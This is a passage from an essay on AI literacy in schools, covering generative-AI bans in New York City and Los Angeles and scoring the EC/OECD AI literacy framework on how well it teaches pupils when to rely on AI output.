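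Civic courses have the opposite weakness, because a class can spend a whole term debating whether AI is good for democracy without finding out how often any system is wrong. But they can raise questions that employers have little reason to pay for, such as whether a city should let software judge housing claims. Employers gain directly from training on the first three questions, so it makes sense to expect them to fund it, with public money going to the fourth. Both kinds of training should include the error counts, because Nadia and the people who vote on whether to keep the benefit system all need to know that it is wrong for one self-employed claimant in eleven.

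### The bans in New York City and Los Angeles

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

The bans may protect skills that children haven't acquired yet, since the Turkish pupils did worse in their maths exam after practising with an ordinary chatbot. A pause also gives a district time to test products before it gives them to hundreds of thousands of children. With so few strong studies of AI in schools, waiting is at least as easy to defend as adopting it quickly.

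But a district can't ban AI use at home. Rostan cites surveys in which 88% of Europeans aged 13 to 15 used AI tools at least several times a week. If young New Yorkers are similar, many will use chatbots for years before they reach high school. Under the ban, they won't have a teacher to point out the chatbots' mistakes, so they will get practice in relying on AI but not in doubting it.

A ban on students' use doesn't have to remove all of that practice. A teacher can print 40 of a chatbot's answers and have her class check them in the library without computers. The Estonian experiment measured reliance using only screenshots of ChatGPT. Pupils can't learn on paper how to respond to a poor answer, by asking a follow-up question or supplying what the prompt left out, and the French workshop had its clearest effect on this skill. The loss is probably small for younger children, but it is larger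 for the 17-year-olds in Los Angeles, who may start a job within a year.

A pupil who hears only that AI is forbidden may pick up the same deferential distrust as Mr Price's class. It would help if the districts published their reasons and the results that would lead them to lift the bans, and let older students argue with both. To find out what effect the bans have, a district could let a random selection of schools hold a few supervised lessons with a chatbot. After a year, it could compare their pupils with others on exams without AI and on a test of whether they accept a chatbot's right answers and reject its wrong ones.

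### One framework scored in full

The European Commission and the OECD launched their AI literacy framework for schools on 18 June 2026, after more than 2,000 people commented on a draft. It is not binding, but it may spread beyond schools, since the preamble to the EU's amended rules suggests that authorities could take it into account when they promote AI literacy at work. The framework, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD and European Union, 2026), describes 19 competences in four domains (Engage with AI, Create with AI, Manage AI and Shape AI). Each competence has a classroom scenario at basic, intermediate and advanced levels, which gives readers 57 scenarios to judge the framework by.

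In the table, a text gets two marks if a teacher who followed it would do what the question asks, one if she would do part of it, and zero if she would do none of it.

| Question | Mark | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| States when to rely and when not | 1 | Pupils learn to verify, but not which answers need it most |
| Requires practice on real errors | 1 | Pupils check AI output for accuracy in five of 57 scenarios |
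| Tests behaviour | 0 | No scenario scores pupils' decisions against the right answers |
| Lets learners question AI's use | 2 | Several scenarios let pupils decide against AI |

**When to rely.** At the basic level, pupils learn why and how to verify AI output. Later they decide whether AI suits a task by weighing factors such as the task's complexity, the need for human judgement, data quality and ethical implications. The AI system's record on similar tasks is missing from these lists. It does come up in the Shape domain, where pupils assess a system with "benchmark tests" and compare how it performs on different inputs. That is close to what Ms Dunn did, but Shape is the most technical of the four domains and builds on the other three, so many pupils may never reach it. The scenarios for those expectations don't involve any counting either. In one, pupils compare their classmates' strategies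 for a word puzzle with an algorithm's, and in another they fill in a description of a tool that a partner has imagined.

One scenario teaches pupils a fixed rule, which is to use AI for summarising and search engines for research. Many chatbots now search the web, so a pupil who memorised the rule would already need a new one.

**Practice on real errors.** In the framework's best scenario, pupils plan a visitor's day in their home town. The teacher hands out an AI system's restaurant recommendations, and pupils check other sources to see whether any are outdated, inaccurate or invented. In the other four, pupils compare a maths solution with the method their teacher taught, check accounts of a historical event against trusted sources, verify claims for a research project, and compare an AI system's measurements for a model garden with their own calculations. These are good exercises because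 pupils can check the output against something independent. But the framework includes no instruction to make sure some of the output is wrong, so a teacher could run all five with output that happens to be correct.

At the advanced level, pupils "justify decisions to accept, revise or reject" AI output. Most courses don't ask pupils to make such decisions, but a fluent pupil can justify a bad one. Nobody tests pupils' behaviour by counting how many right answers they reject and how many wrong ones they accept.

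PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, will assess media and AI literacy for the first time in 2029, according to KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026). The OECD and European Commission present the framework as a contribution to that assessment. Education ministers read PISA's rankings closely, and whether those rankings reward judgement will depend on the test's mix of questions. A test made up only of fakes and errors would put the most suspicious country first. For example, pupils in one country might reject 90% of wrong AI answers and 60% of right ones, while pupils in another reject 70% of wrong answers and only 10% of right ones. If every AI answer in the test were wrong, the first country would score 90% and the second 70%. If half were right, the first would score 65% and the second 80%.

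A school couldn't use even a well-designed PISA test to find out whether last month's lesson worked, because PISA compares samples of pupils from different countries and runs only every few years.

The framework is strongest on questioning the use of AI. In one scenario, the teacher calls out everyday tasks and pupils walk to a corner of the room marked "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure", then defend their choice and move if someone persuades them. In another, they debate whether AI should be used at all for jobs such as moderating online content. Rowe (2026), in an article published for the framework's launch and also titled *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, says that refusing AI can be a responsible and informed choice. Pupils also consult their school's guidelines on AI, but no scenario has them ask whether the guidelines are right.

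The framework closes one question it could have left open. It teaches pupils as fact that AI "lacks authentic context or understanding", and one scenario treats "AI understands like humans" and "AI is always correct" as the same kind of myth. These claims differ because a class can disprove the second in ten minutes, while philosophers still argue about what understanding would require. The lesson may also mislead pupils about reliability, because a system can lack human understanding and still diagnose rare diseases better than a doctor. The framework could easily let pupils debate the first claim and test the second.

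The framework scores four out of eight, but the pattern of marks is more useful than the total. The framework should make pupils good at deciding whether to use AI, but would help them much less in deciding whether to believe its output. It shows little sign of teaching mere compliance or enthusiasm.

A teacher could fix most of this with the restaurant lesson. She would ask an AI system for 20 recommendations in the town and 20 in the capital, and check all 40 herself beforehand to make sure they included both good and bad ones. As in the history practice lessons, students would decide on each recommendation before looking anything up, then count the bad ones they had accepted and the good ones they had rejected. They would also compare the system's errors for the two places. At the end, she could ask whether the visitor would have been better off with a leaflet from the tourist office.
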